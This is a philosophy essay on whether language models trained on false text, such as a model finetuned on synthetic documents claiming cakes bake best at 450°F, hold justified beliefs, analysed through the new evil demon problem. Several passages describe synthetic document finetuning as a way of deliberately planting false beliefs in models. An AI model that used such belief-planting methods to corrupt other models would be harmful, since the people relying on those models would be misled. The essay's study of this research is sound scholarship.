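# The new evil demon problem and language models trained on false text

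## Being justified and being deceived

The new evil demon problem is a puzzle in epistemology, the study of knowledge and belief. It concerns someone whose inner life is exactly like yours, with the same experiences, memories and habits of reasoning, except that a demon produces all of it and nearly everything this person believes about the outside world is false. Your double knows far less than you do, but most philosophers who have discussed the case think your double's beliefs are no less justified than yours. This is a problem for theories that tie justification to getting things right. The victims in these stories are people, but language models, the systems behind chatbots, are an unusual new candidate because people choose the text a model learns from and can fill it with falsehoods.

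In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained models on machine-written documents that treated various false claims as fact, including that cakes bake best at 450°F rather than the usual 350°F. When asked to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, one model assumed that the ovens ran at 450°F. Suppose there were thousands of these documents, they all agreed, and the model had no way to test the claim. Cakes baked at that temperature will burn, but is the model at fault for believing what it does?

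### What training leaves behind

A language model takes in text and gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it. Most of what is in the weights comes from pretraining. Developers gather an enormous body of text, called a training corpus, run the model over it, and repeatedly adjust the weights until the model's probabilities come close to how the text actually continues.

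Finetuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on much less material and often with a different target. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) describes one common version, in which people rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers adjust the original model's weights to favour answers that would score well. The cake claim was introduced by a simpler method, synthetic document finetuning, which is more training on text, but with every document treating the chosen claim as true.

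A prompt is the text that someone gives a model at the moment of use, and it leaves the weights alone. If you write in the prompt that cakes bake at 450°F, the sentence is there for the model to draw on, and when you delete the prompt the sentence is gone. After finetuning, no document is in front of the model at all. The developers could have erased every one of them. What remains is a slightly different set of numbers, and 450°F is what comes out when somebody asks about cakes. (Models can recite some passages of their training text word for word, but they do that from the weights too. There is no shelf of documents for them to consult.)

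The cake model is not quite like someone who has only ever heard one account, because its weights also retain what it learned in pretraining, where ordinary recipes presumably gave 350°F.

### Whether there is a belief to assess

Only beliefs can be justified or unjustified in the sense at issue, so the question about the cake model assumes that the model has beliefs, or something enough like them. This assumption is plausible enough to work with, because the model both states the claim and relies on it to work out something else. But this behaviour does not settle whether the model has beliefs, and there is a good argument that some models have none.

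Hofweber and colleagues distinguish carrying information from having beliefs. They point out that you can learn about the world from a dictionary, or about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, though neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. They are willing to grant that a model's internal states represent the world, and they ask what would make such a state a *belief*. Their answer is that a belief is defective simply for being false. It is a mistake to believe falsely that you are head chef at a French restaurant, but not to imagine it.

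The internal states of a model that has only been pretrained serve to predict text, and a state that does this well is successful whether or not it is true. If the model builds up a whole picture of the world because having one helps with prediction, and a simpler, inaccurate picture happens to predict the corpus best, then the inaccurate picture is a success by the standard of pretraining. Hofweber and colleagues therefore argue that none of these states is a belief. On their view, norms of rationality don't apply to the model, so it is *arational*, like a toaster, rather than *irrational*, like a person with contradictory beliefs.

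Hofweber and colleagues do not extend this to every model. If finetuning rewards truthful answers, truth becomes part of what the model's internal states are for, and those states can become beliefs. Slocum and colleagues tested the cake claim on models that had gone beyond pretraining, including a version of Llama tuned to follow instructions. Hofweber and colleagues wrote before that experiment, but their argument seems to allow that such models could have beliefs, at least if the earlier tuning rewarded truthfulness. By the same argument, a model that had only gone through pretraining, on a corpus full of falsehoods, would have no beliefs about cakes, so there would be nothing to call justified or unjustified.

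One might resist the inference from what a training process selects for to what the resulting states are supposed to do. Natural selection favoured human brains for helping people leave descendants, but hardly anyone concludes from this that humans have no beliefs.

### Four things to keep apart

Truth depends on how the world is. A cake needs about 350°F even in a town where nobody has ever baked one. What someone believes depends on their state of mind, so an apprentice can confidently turn the dial to 450°F, believing that this is the right temperature, and be wrong.

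A belief is justified when someone holds it as it ought to be held. A belief can have either justification or truth without the other. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, gives the example of a person who believes, for no good reason, that the number of stars in the universe is even, and who happens to be right. That belief is true but unjustified. Now suppose that a prankster at the printer's has altered every cookbook the apprentice owns. The apprentice's belief in 450°F is false, but it is hard to say what the apprentice should have done differently.

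Knowledge requires more than justification. A baker who has tried several temperatures and checked them with a thermometer knows that 350°F works. Philosophers used to say that knowledge was justified true belief, until Edmund Gettier produced counterexamples in 1963. *Internalism Defended* (Feldman and Conee 2001) uses a case of the same type. Smith has excellent reasons to think that Jones, who works in the same office, owns a Ford, and infers that someone in the office owns a Ford. Jones is only pretending to own one, but by coincidence another colleague does. Smith's conclusion is true and justified, but Smith doesn't know it.

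The word "justification" is ambiguous because it can also mean the activity of giving reasons. In *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40*, Graham separates this narrow sense from a broad one, in which justification is a good standing that a belief may have whether or not anybody can argue for it. Children too young to talk, for example, have justified beliefs in the broad sense about what is in front of them. The broad sense is the one that matters for models. The narrow sense would be of little use, since a chatbot can produce a fluent defence of nearly anything.

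Calling the model "at fault" might mean that its belief is unjustified or that it deserves blame for holding it, and these can differ. In Beddor's example, the speed limit is 60 mph, and a driver whose speedometer reads 59 is doing 61 because the speedometer has broken without any sign of it. The driver has broken the rule but has an excellent excuse. Similarly, some philosophers hold that the demon's victim believes without justification but is not to blame.

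The demon's victim may be more than blameless. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* reports Robert Audi's point that a person brainwashed into a belief may also be blameless, yet the victim, who responds sensibly to vivid experience, seems to be doing better. It isn't obvious which of the two the cake model resembles. It was trained on thousands of documents that agreed with each other, which seems like having evidence, but the training adjusted its weights until it produced the desired answer, and that seems more like brainwashing.

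### Three theories of justification

In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) compared bad ways of forming beliefs, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization, with good ones, such as perception, memory and sound reasoning. Goldman proposed that they differ in reliability, since the good ones mostly produce true beliefs and the bad ones produce many errors. According to this view, called process reliabilism, a belief is justified only if the kind of process that produced it yields mostly true beliefs. Goldman set no exact threshold because the everyday notion of justification is vague, but he did not require perfect reliability, so a justified belief can be false. Justification comes in degrees. If you get a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards away, your belief that it is a goat is better justified than if you glimpsed it at a great distance.

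Reasoning needs a further condition, because flawless reasoning from false premises can lead to false conclusions. Goldman calls a process *conditionally* reliable if enough of its outputs are true when its inputs are true. A belief from such a process is justified if the beliefs it started from were justified. A chain of such beliefs begins with processes, such as perception, that don't take beliefs as inputs and have to be reliable outright. The theory is therefore historical. Two believers could be in the same condition today and differ in justification because they formed their beliefs differently. This could be true of a model whose beliefs all come from a training run that is over.

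Mentalism rules that out. According to Feldman and Conee, who defend it, any two possible individuals who are exactly alike mentally are also exactly alike in what they are justified in believing, and to what extent. "Mentally" here covers standing dispositions as well as whatever is in the mind at the moment. They argue from pairs of cases. In one, Bob and Ray are sitting in an air-conditioned hotel lobby, and both believe that it is very warm outside because of the forecast in yesterday's newspaper. Bob then steps outside and feels the heat. His belief is now better justified than Ray's because his mental state has changed. Feldman and Conee find the same pattern in their other examples and generalize from it, but admit that they have no proof that there are no exceptions.

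Access internalism is closely related to mentalism. Feldman and Conee quote the philosopher Laurence BonJour's version, on which everything needed to justify a person's belief must be "cognitively accessible to that person", meaning roughly that the person can become aware of it by reflection. They suspect that philosophers have conflated the two views by assuming that whatever is in the mind and bears on justification is also open to reflection. One of Beddor's examples distinguishes the two. If a memory is so deeply repressed that it would take years of therapy to recover, a mentalist can still count it as bearing on justification, but an access internalist can't. Such cases may be marginal for people, but they look less marginal for models, because a good deal in a model's weights may affect its output without the model being able to report it.

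### Two demons

Descartes introduced the original demon in the *Meditations* to raise doubt. When you seem to be sitting in a chair, a powerful deceiver could be giving you exactly the same experience with no chair there, and you can't tell from the experience which situation you are in. The sceptic concludes that you aren't justified in believing in the chair, and that no one is justified in believing much about the outside world.

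Reliabilists answer the sceptic that if your senses mostly get things right, your belief in the chair is justified, and the mere possibility of a demon doesn't change that. Lehrer and Cohen (1983), in *Justification, Truth, and Coherence*, accept that reliabilism escapes the sceptic in this way, but they use the demon to object to reliabilism itself. Suppose a demon (or a malevolent scientist) really has made our perception, memory and reasoning unreliable without our knowing it. Reliabilism then implies that our beliefs are unjustified, which they call unacceptable, since our experience and reasoning would be just what they are now. "Justification is a normative concept", they write, an assessment of how well someone has pursued the goal of believing truly, and improbable bad luck shouldn't remove it.

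In this version, we stipulate that the demon exists and we know which beliefs are false. The only open question is how to assess the person who holds them. The cake model is a case of this kind, because Slocum and colleagues knew the right oven temperature all along.

The idea was Cohen's, and Graham reports that he had it as a graduate student at the University of Arizona. In a note to their 1983 paper, Lehrer and Cohen attribute the criticisms of reliabilism to Cohen and the positive theory to Lehrer. Cohen then developed the problem alone in *Justification and truth* (1984). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) also credits John Pollock, Richard Feldman and Richard Foley, who published on the problem in 1984 or 1985.

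On Lehrer's theory, a belief is justified if it is probable given everything else the person accepts, including what they accept about their own reliability. The demon's victim easily passes that test. But the 1983 paper also concedes that there is "some reason for saying" that victims of such deception are less well justified than they think. It calls the kind of justification they lack "verific" justification, which would survive the removal of every error from what they accept.

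## The argument from the deceived duplicate

In Graham's version of the story, Norma is walking around a park, and what she sees is really there. Vicki is floating in a vat of nutrients while a supercomputer gives her the same perceptual experiences that Norma is having. Vicki can't detect the deception, so she too believes that she is walking around a park. She is Norma's *internal duplicate*, meaning a believer exactly like another on the inside, whatever its surroundings. The *new evil demon intuition* is the judgment that a deceived internal duplicate is no less justified than its undeceived counterpart.

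Anyone who accepts it can argue against process reliabilism in a few lines. In the version that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The beliefs of our deceived internal duplicates are no less justified than our own.
2. Those beliefs come from wholly unreliable processes.
3. Therefore, a belief can be justified even if an unreliable process produced it.

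This conclusion contradicts process reliabilism. The argument also needs the assumption that our own beliefs are justified. Otherwise a sceptic could accept step 1 by holding that nobody is justified in believing anything. Step 2 looks secure because it is part of the story, although some reliabilists reply that what matters is how Vicki's processes would perform outside the vat. Most of the dispute has been over step 1.

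### Justified at all, or just as justified

In *A Plea for Epistemic Excuses*, Littlejohn separates the claim that the victim's beliefs have the same standing as ours from the claim that they are justified at all. The sceptic accepts the first claim but denies that anyone's beliefs are justified. One could also hold that the victim has some justification, but less than we do. *The New Evil Demon Problem and the Nature of Evidence* defends a view that leaves room for this position. On that view, our evidence includes publicly known facts about the world. A radically deceived person lacks this evidence but can often have justified beliefs anyway.

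The modest claim is enough to refute the thesis that justification requires reliability. If Vicki's belief that there is a tree ahead has just enough justification to count as justified, then an unreliable process has produced a justified belief. Mentalism needs the stronger claim, because it doesn't allow mental duplicates to differ even in how justified their beliefs are. Lehrer and Cohen made the stronger claim from the start, writing that we would be "just as well justified" if the demon were real.

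Egeland (2018), in *The demon that makes us go mental*, describes a less extravagant case. Claire collects ancient artefacts and remembers her sellers as honest, but many of them are scam artists, and her Viking ring is a replica. Her internal duplicate, Blaire, has honest sellers and a genuine ring. Most people would presumably say that Claire is justified in believing that her ring is old. But Littlejohn, in an earlier paper that Egeland is answering, argued that she need not be as justified as Blaire. Blaire knows that her sellers are trustworthy, so that fact is part of her evidence, and Claire has no such fact to rely on. To hold that they have the same evidence, you would have to say that we never know such things about the world, that a falsehood can be evidence, or that knowing something isn't enough to make it part of your evidence.

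Egeland accepts that falsehoods can be evidence. Claire's conviction that her sellers were honest supports her belief about the ring just as Blaire's does, and the difference between them is that Blaire has knowledge. This is a reasonable answer, though it won't move anyone who thinks that evidence consists of facts. (Claire is also a better comparison for the cake model than Vicki is. She is wrong about one subject, and she is wrong because of what others told her.)

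Littlejohn has another argument against equality. In his example, Coop, a deceived duplicate, has no hands but believes that he does. Littlejohn thinks that if your reasons for believing that you have hands were no better than Coop's, you shouldn't go on believing it. Egeland replies that Coop's reasons are good ones, since he seems to see his hands, to feel them and to use them every day. Littlejohn's argument seems to draw on the old sceptical worry that reasons are no good if you could have them and still be wrong. Reliabilists can't reasonably appeal to that worry, because they allow justified false beliefs.

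### What supports the intuition

Cohen supported step 1 in 1984 with two considerations, both of which Littlejohn quotes. The first is that if the demon were real, our experience would be just as it is now, so we would keep all our present reasons for believing what we do. These include our reasons for thinking that perception is reliable, which we would still have even if it were unreliable without our knowing.

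The other consideration is responsibility. Cohen argues that because justification is normative, someone whose belief is appropriate to the available evidence "is not to be held responsible for circumstances beyond his ken". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds related arguments from other philosophers that the victim seems to have done her duty as a believer and that she seems rational. Anyone who calls her irrational, the second argument goes, ought to be able to show where her reasoning goes wrong.

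The appeal to responsibility is the weaker of the two. Whether an act is permissible is also a normative question, and the answer often depends on facts that the person acting couldn't have known, as it did for the driver with the broken speedometer. A reliabilist can agree that justification is normative and hold that it also depends on facts the believer couldn't have known. The appeal to reasons is harder to answer because it doesn't involve responsibility.

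As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Ralph Wedgwood pointed out in 2002 that the argument does not depend on reliability in particular. He turned it against every *externalist* theory of justification, meaning any theory on which something outside the believer's mind can make a difference to justification. For any such external condition, we can describe two believers who are mentally alike but differ in whether they meet it. If they are still equally justified, the condition makes no difference to justification. For this to work, "mentally alike" has to leave out states such as knowing or seeing that something is so, because nobody can know that it is raining unless it is. Otherwise Norma and Vicki would not be mentally alike. With those states left out, the argument threatens the view that only knowledge is justified belief, along with theories that require our faculties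 to work as they were meant to.

Michael Bergmann's *Externalist justification without reliability* (2004) shows that an externalist can drop the reliability requirement and remain an externalist. Bergmann agrees that demon victims can have justified beliefs, and he explains justification by proper function. He accepts the whole three-step argument. His view does not satisfy Wedgwood, because two minds could be alike today while only one of them has faculties that work as they should. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bergmann concedes that only some of our deceived duplicates are justified.

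So Wedgwood needs the intuition to hold to exactly the same degree for every duplicate, however strange its origins, which is a strong requirement. Vicki is an ordinary person in a dreadful situation, and we can easily judge that she is reasoning well. Graham mentions another version in which a duplicate of a human brain floats in a pool on a barren rock, with no causal connection to any human being. It is much less clear whether that brain is reasoning well, or even whether it has a mind like ours.

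### Splitting justification in two

Some reliabilists have tried to keep both the theory and the intuition by separating two senses of "justified". In 1988 Goldman distinguished strong from weak justification. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a belief is *strongly* justified only if the processes that produced it are reliable in the kind of environment where the believer formed it. It is *weakly* justified if an unreliable process produced it but the believer is blameless for holding it. Norma's beliefs are strongly justified and Vicki's are weakly justified, so both women's beliefs are justified in some sense.

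Laurence BonJour objected that people judge the victims to be *at least as* justified as we are, whereas Goldman gives them a different and apparently inferior kind of justification. On these definitions the two kinds can't overlap, since weak justification requires an unreliable process. If we dropped that requirement and defined weak justification as blamelessness alone, Norma and Vicki would have it equally. But so would the brainwashed believer in Audi's comparison, who seems worse off than Vicki.

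Kent Bach and Mylan Engel instead distinguished *personal* justification, which a person has in believing something, from *doxastic* justification, which belongs to the belief. When we say that Vicki is justified, we mean that she doesn't hold her beliefs because of some defect in her. She is as careful as Norma and reasons as well, so they are equally justified as people. Reliabilism, however, is a theory about beliefs, and it can still count Vicki's as unjustified because they come from a process that gets nearly everything wrong. This distinction addresses BonJour's point better than Goldman's proposal does, because Vicki has exactly as much personal justification as Norma.

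"Vicki is justified in believing that there is a tree" and "Vicki's belief that there is a tree is justified" seem to mean the same thing. Jonathan Kvanvig and Christopher Menzel argued in 1990 that the first logically entails the second. If they are right, Bach and Engel can't accept the first and deny the second. Opponents of Kvanvig and Menzel say that we need some such distinction between judging the person and judging the belief anyway, to make sense of the difference between excusing and justifying. That seems right for actions, since a good person can do the wrong thing by mistake. The next reply has to show that it is also right for beliefs.

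### An excellent excuse

Timothy Williamson and Littlejohn hold that only beliefs amounting to knowledge are justified, so they have to say that Vicki's beliefs are unjustified. Williamson, whom Egeland quotes, argues that we are tempted to think otherwise because the victim has a "cast-iron excuse", but that "excusable failure is not normatively equivalent to success."

Williamson analyzes this using three norms. The primary norm of belief might be to believe only what you know. A secondary norm is to be the sort of person who generally complies with the primary one. A tertiary norm is to do what that sort of person would do in your situation. Vicki breaks the primary norm with nearly every belief she forms, but a sensible person in her vat would form the same beliefs, so she satisfies the tertiary norm. Williamson thinks this gives her only an excuse.

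Littlejohn discusses Bernard Williams's example of someone who drinks from a glass of petrol, thinking it is gin. The drinker might say indignantly that this was a perfectly rational thing to do, since nobody expects petrol in a cocktail glass. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath call this speech a justification. Littlejohn answers that a good *excuse* would sound the same. If the drinker had noticed the smell and carried on regardless, there would be no excuse either, because an excuse of this kind works only for someone who has taken care and thought sensibly. We would therefore approve of Vicki in the same way if she had only an excuse, so our approval can't show that she has a justification.

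Egeland defends the intuition with James Pryor's example of three men in sceptical scenarios. The first ignores his perceptual evidence and believes whatever he likes. The second tries his best to follow the evidence but fails because a drug distorts his reasoning. The third follows the evidence successfully. The second and third men are both blameless, but only the third seems justified. If Williamson describes them both as "blameless but unjustified", he misses this important difference.

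Egeland says Williamson cannot recover it by appealing to dispositions, and uses one of Williamson's own cases to explain why. A machine briefly scrambles the working memory of Connie, a competent mathematician, and she confidently announces that 179 both is and is not prime. Her general disposition to reason well is intact, as it is in the man who follows his evidence, but her belief is plainly unjustified while his seems fine.

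Littlejohn has a better answer, which adds P. F. Strawson's category of *exemptions* to justifications and excuses. We exempt infants and people whose rational capacities are missing or impaired, because it makes no sense to hold them to account. Excuses are for people whose capacities work. The drugged man is therefore exempt and the man who follows his evidence is excused, so the two differ, as Pryor's example requires, but neither is justified.

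At this point the dispute is close to a standoff. Egeland reports Brent Madison's suggestion that internalists simply add that the successful victim is more than excused. But they need a reason for adding it, and the comparison with a drugged man doesn't provide one. Williamson's side has a similar gap. In *What is the tertiary norm of belief?*, Dykstra says that Williamson's argument relies on cases where a belief satisfies the tertiary norm but is intuitively unjustified. Dykstra argues that the beliefs in these cases don't satisfy the norm once we state it carefully, so Williamson needs another reason to deny that satisfying it is enough for justification.

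In *Epistemic Blame and the New Evil Demon Problem*, Ballarini questions whether talk of blame belongs in this debate at all. The excuse reply sounds natural because the difference between being right and being blameless is familiar from moral matters. Ballarini considers three accounts of that difference, based on attitudes such as resentment, on wronging someone, and on responding to reasons, and concludes that none can be applied to belief in a way that explains the intuition away.

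### Where reliabilists stand now

In a 2024 survey of the problem, Graham sorts reliabilists' replies into two groups. The "heroic" reply (Ernest Sosa's label) is that Vicki's beliefs are not justified, because justification is supposed to be a good route to truth and her beliefs have no chance of being true. Jack Lyons and Thomas Senor both take this line. Sanford Goldberg did too, but has told Graham that he changed his mind. These philosophers usually grant that Vicki is rational, and they suspect internalists of using "rational" and "justified" interchangeably. The other reply, which Graham calls "the party line", is that Vicki's beliefs are justified because her ways of forming them are reliable in some special set of circumstances.

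Graham defends a version of the second reply in which justification comes in grades. Vicki has the first grade because her perceptual system, whose function is to reliably produce true beliefs, is working normally. The second grade also requires normal conditions, so Norma has it and Vicki doesn't. Graham compares Vicki to a car on a garage lift, whose parts may all be running as they should although the car isn't going anywhere.

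Graham accepts that Vicki has some justification but denies that she has as much as Norma. He thinks a duplicate's perceptual system would justify nothing if it had never been reliable in the conditions that shaped it, however convincing the experiences it produced. I find this the most promising of the reliabilist replies, but it doesn't concede everything Cohen claims. Someone who feels strongly that Vicki and Norma are *equally* justified will still think Graham has left something out.

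### What people say when asked

Philosophers have often called the intuition overwhelming. In *The Radicalism of Truth-insensitive Epistemology*, Turri asked non-philosophers and got the opposite result.

One of the three experiments gave 210 people a story about Victor, who seems to see a fox. In one version he is on his patio and the fox is there. In another he is a brain in a vat. Turri analysed the answers of the 165 people who passed a comprehension check. When Victor was looking at a fox, 79% said that he had good evidence and 91% said that he *should* believe he was looking at one. When he was a brain in a vat, those figures fell to 28% and 39%. In a further experiment, 91 people read about a man on a patio and a brain in a vat side by side. 72 leaned towards saying that the man had better evidence, and 18 said that the evidence was equally good.

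These results count against the claim that the intuition is common sense, but they give little support to reliabilism. In a third version of the fox story, Victor was on his patio, healthy, and simply mistaken. People judged him about as harshly as the brain in the vat, and 29% said that he had good evidence. The largest experiment, with 961 participants, found a similar effect in everyday cases. In one story, a woman checks whether she owns a certain watch by looking at an extremely accurate inventory. When the inventory happened to be wrong, people were much less willing to say that she should believe it outright. Their judgments depended on whether the belief was true, and reliabilists don't think that a justified belief has to be true.

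The wording may have contributed to the result. People reading about Victor had to choose between saying that he "has good evidence" and that he "only thinks he has good evidence", and those who wanted to register that he is wrong may have been drawn to the second option. Mortini, in *Epistemic Justification and the Folk Conceptual Gap*, argues more generally that epistemic justification is a technical notion that surveys should explain before asking about it. Without an explanation, people may take "justified" in a moral or practical sense. Mortini mainly criticizes other surveys, but says Turri's doesn't obviously settle questions about justification in particular. Egeland considers philosophers the experts and would give more weight to what they say.

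The question about blame was the exception, with no real difference between the two cases. When the fox was there, 22% of people said that someone could properly blame Victor for his belief, and 19% said so when he was in the vat. People's answers about blame also did not predict their answers about evidence or about what Victor should believe. Turri suggests that philosophers may have an unusual intuition about justification, or a normal one about blamelessness that they have misdescribed.

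### A believer nobody can blame

A language model is a good test of that second suggestion because it is a believer that can't be blamed for anything. If those who defend the deceived mean only that the deceived are blameless, they should have nothing left to say about the model.

It would be odd to seriously hold a chatbot to account for a belief, and any blame for a false corpus seems to belong to whoever assembled it. If models can't deserve blame, then the cake model is blameless, but so is a model that answers at random. Goldman's weak justification becomes far too easy to get, because any belief that a model acquired by an unreliable process would automatically have it.

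The excuse reply also changes, because in Littlejohn's terms a model that nobody can hold to account is exempt, like an infant, so excuses don't apply to it. Littlejohn and Williamson could still say that the cake model's belief is unjustified because it isn't knowledge. But if we think well of the belief, they can't explain that by saying the model has an excellent excuse.

A believer who is exempt from blame can still have justified beliefs. Nobody blames a baby for its beliefs, but a baby who sees a ball roll behind the sofa can be justified in believing that the ball is there. Some of what Bach and Engel called personal justification may also still apply to a model, since we can ask whether it has some defect without asking whether it is to blame. But we would then learn about the model in general, and little about whether it should believe that cakes bake at 450°F.

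Suppose someone pastes a railway timetable into a prompt and asks two models when the next train leaves. The timetable lists 9:15, but this is a misprint, and the train leaves at 9:40. One model answers 9:15 and the other answers 11:30, which isn't in the timetable. Both are wrong and neither is to blame, but the first did better because its answer fits the evidence it had. Pryor's drugged man differed in the same way from the man who followed his evidence, and with models no one would be tempted to attribute the difference to blame.

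One might object that models can deserve a distinctly epistemic kind of blame. Brown, in *What Is Epistemic Blame?*, gives the example of someone who dogmatically keeps a belief after receiving evidence that undermines it, and a model can certainly do that. If that is enough to deserve epistemic blame, then some models deserve it and others don't, and calling a model "blameless" is informative. But "blameless" then means that the model's belief responded properly to its evidence, so the judgment still depends on how well the belief fits the evidence.

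So only one of Cohen's two considerations, the one about reasons, carries over to models. To argue that a deceived model is as justified as an undeceived one, we would have to show that its beliefs fit its evidence equally well. This is easy to check in the timetable case, because the timetable is in the prompt, but harder for the cake model, which was given no documents.

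## What counts as an internal duplicate of a model

Cohen's argument compares two believers who are alike on the inside, one of whom is deceived. Human pairs like this exist only in stories. Pairs of language models are easier to describe precisely, but it is also easy to pick the wrong pair.

### The same text in two worlds

We can write a training run as

*w* = *A*(*D*, *s*)

where *D* is the corpus, *A* is the training algorithm, *s* is the random seed, and *w* is the set of weights that comes out at the end. The seed is a number that fixes every choice the program makes at random, such as the starting values of the weights and the order of the documents.

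This formula doesn't depend on whether *D* is true. Suppose *D* includes several thousand documents that give 1931 as the year a certain bridge opened. In one world, the bridge did open in 1931. In another, it opened in 1934, and forgers produced the same documents, letter for letter. Running *A* on *D* with the same seed gives the same *w* in both worlds. If someone asks both models in the same words when the bridge opened, both run the same computation and answer 1931, which is correct only in the first world.

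These two models correspond to Norma and Vicki, so a mentalist who grants that models have beliefs should say the two models are equally justified in believing 1931.

The bridge models also match from the start of training, since every intermediate set of weights in one run has an exact match in the other. Similarly, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the demon story, your deceived counterpart has been mentally just like you since birth. Even an internalist who cares how a believer reached its present state will find no internal difference between the models.

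Real training runs are not usually this repeatable. Computers round the result of nearly every addition, so the order in which they add a long list of numbers affects the last digits, and graphics chips don't always use the same order. *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026) reports that reruns with the same seed still differed by up to about 0.02 nats, a unit of prediction error. But Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, made training exactly repeatable for a model with 1.61 billion weights by using a fixed order for every sum and a data order that depended only on the seed and the corpus. Anyone can rerun a training step on a different kind of machine and get the same result to the last bit.

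The argument would survive some noise. Rounding errors depend on the hardware, not on when the bridge opened, so any given *w* is as likely in the forged world as in the honest one, and we can consider a case where both worlds produce the same *w*. The two training runs do need the same seed, though. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on identical data produced distinguishable output if they had different starting weights or saw the data in a different order, so such models are not duplicates.

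The cake model's undeceived double exists in a world where cakes do bake best at 450°F. It must have the same weights as the cake model, so it too was pretrained on recipes that gave 350°F, but in its world those recipes were wrong. If mentalism applies to models, it implies that the two are equally justified in believing that 450°F is best, although finetuning deceived one and corrected the other.

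### Different text, different beliefs

A model trained on an accurate corpus and a model trained on a false one are not internal duplicates, even if they share an algorithm and a seed. Because *D* differs, *w* differs too, and one model answers 350°F while the other answers 450°F. The new evil demon intuition therefore doesn't apply to this pair.

A finetuned model is also not a duplicate of its earlier self. If *D*′ is the set of synthetic documents, *A*′ the finetuning algorithm and *s*′ its seed, the new weights are *w*′ = *A*′(*w*, *D*′, *s*′). Finetuning starts from *w* instead of random numbers and produces a model that gives different answers. The judgment that Norma and Vicki are equally justified implies nothing about Norma and a cousin who grew up with different encyclopedias, or about Norma before and after she reads a dishonest book.

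We could reach a verdict about these pairs by assuming, for example, that each model responds equally well to the text it was given, and that believers who respond equally well to equally strong evidence are equally justified. The second assumption is close to *evidentialism*, the version of internalism that Feldman and Conee favour, on which justification depends entirely on evidence. The first is a claim about how training works, and we can partly test it. Two models trained with the same algorithm might not respond equally well to their texts, just as someone who believes whatever they read last treats every book the same way but responds badly to most of them.

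The best evidence comes from *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026). Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems. In the main experiment, each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in some corpora, and in others they followed one false rule for each type of problem. Krestnikov then added up the probabilities the model gave to the correct solution and to every wrong solution the error generator could have written, and measured the correct solution's share of the total. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its corpus would score 50%.

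In the largest of these models, with 86 million weights, the correct solution's share was 59.0% against random errors but only 48.8% against the consistent false rules. The second figure fell slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter. The smaller models showed no preference for the correct solution in either condition. So training partly filtered out random errors in the largest model, but it did not filter out errors that followed a consistent rule.

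One false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in each problem, was an exception to this pattern. The correct solution came out ahead, at 55.6%, and Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this. But models with up to about 3 billion weights fit the main finding. When they could learn which wrong answer went with which problem, the correct share fell from about 55% to about 43%.

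This gives the premise some support when the false corpus is as consistent as the true one, as the cake documents were. But treating truth and falsehood alike is not the same as responding well to both. If a textbook gave two incompatible answers to every arithmetic problem, a student who accepted each half the time would be impartial but unreasonable, because the student could check the arithmetic. Krestnikov's models may have been too small to check. The bridge's opening date is a better case for the premise because it can't be worked out by reasoning alone.

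The premise is much less plausible for a model before and after finetuning. The cake model's text includes both the old recipes and the new documents, and a good response to all of it would presumably weigh the two together, regardless of order. Finetuning instead adjusts the weights to fit the new documents alone. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* found that the effects of data order faded as the models saw more of the same data, but its documents were randomly shuffled, whereas finetuning puts all the new documents at the end. If their position made the difference, the finetuned model responded less well to its text than the original model did to its own.

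### What the model's words are about

The two bridge models are internal duplicates, but the argument still depends on the assumption that they have the same belief. According to *content externalism*, what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings and history. If this is right, internal duplicates can have different beliefs.

The best-known argument for it is Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, which Mandelkern and Linzen retell in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023). Twin Earth is just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is not H₂O but another compound, XYZ. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people on both planets used the word "water" in the same way and had no beliefs about the liquid's composition. But the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because that was the liquid people on each planet had been talking about.

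Putnam also considered a brain that has spent its whole life in a vat like Vicki's. In *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, Chalmers (2003) explains the argument that the brain's word "brain" refers to things in the world it perceives, not to organs like itself in the world outside, so it is wrong if it thinks "I am a brain in a vat". But if its word "tree" similarly refers to trees in the simulation, it may be right when it thinks there is a tree ahead. A Vicki who had always lived in the vat might hardly be deceived.

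Chalmers also concludes that such a being has mostly true beliefs, but thinks Putnam's theory of reference is too loose to establish this. The word "phlogiston" had many causal connections to the world but referred to nothing. Chalmers instead starts from the possibility that physics rests on computation. If we discovered this about our own world, we would conclude that tables are made of something unexpected, not that there are no tables. According to Chalmers, someone who has always lived in a simulation is in the same position. Neo, the hero of *The Matrix*, is right to think he has hair, although the hair he is thinking of is made of bits.

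What counts as an internal duplicate matters for reliabilism because the demon argument needs a victim who has the same thoughts as us but mostly false beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the reply that no lifelong victim could be mentally just like us. Home world reliabilism builds on this reply.

*Brain in a Vat* (2023) compares current language models to Putnam's brain, since they have access only to statistical patterns in text. If the comparison were exact, a model trained only on fabricated text might have true beliefs about something else instead of false beliefs about our world. But a corpus differs from the vat computer's signals because the people who wrote it used words that already referred to things.

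Mandelkern and Linzen illustrate this with Luke, who has never heard of the mathematician Peano until he reads, in a single sentence, that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. In fact, Gödel proved it. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel, even though his only substantive belief about "Peano" fits Gödel. The name refers to Peano because its history leads back to him through other speakers. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would have said nothing about anybody.

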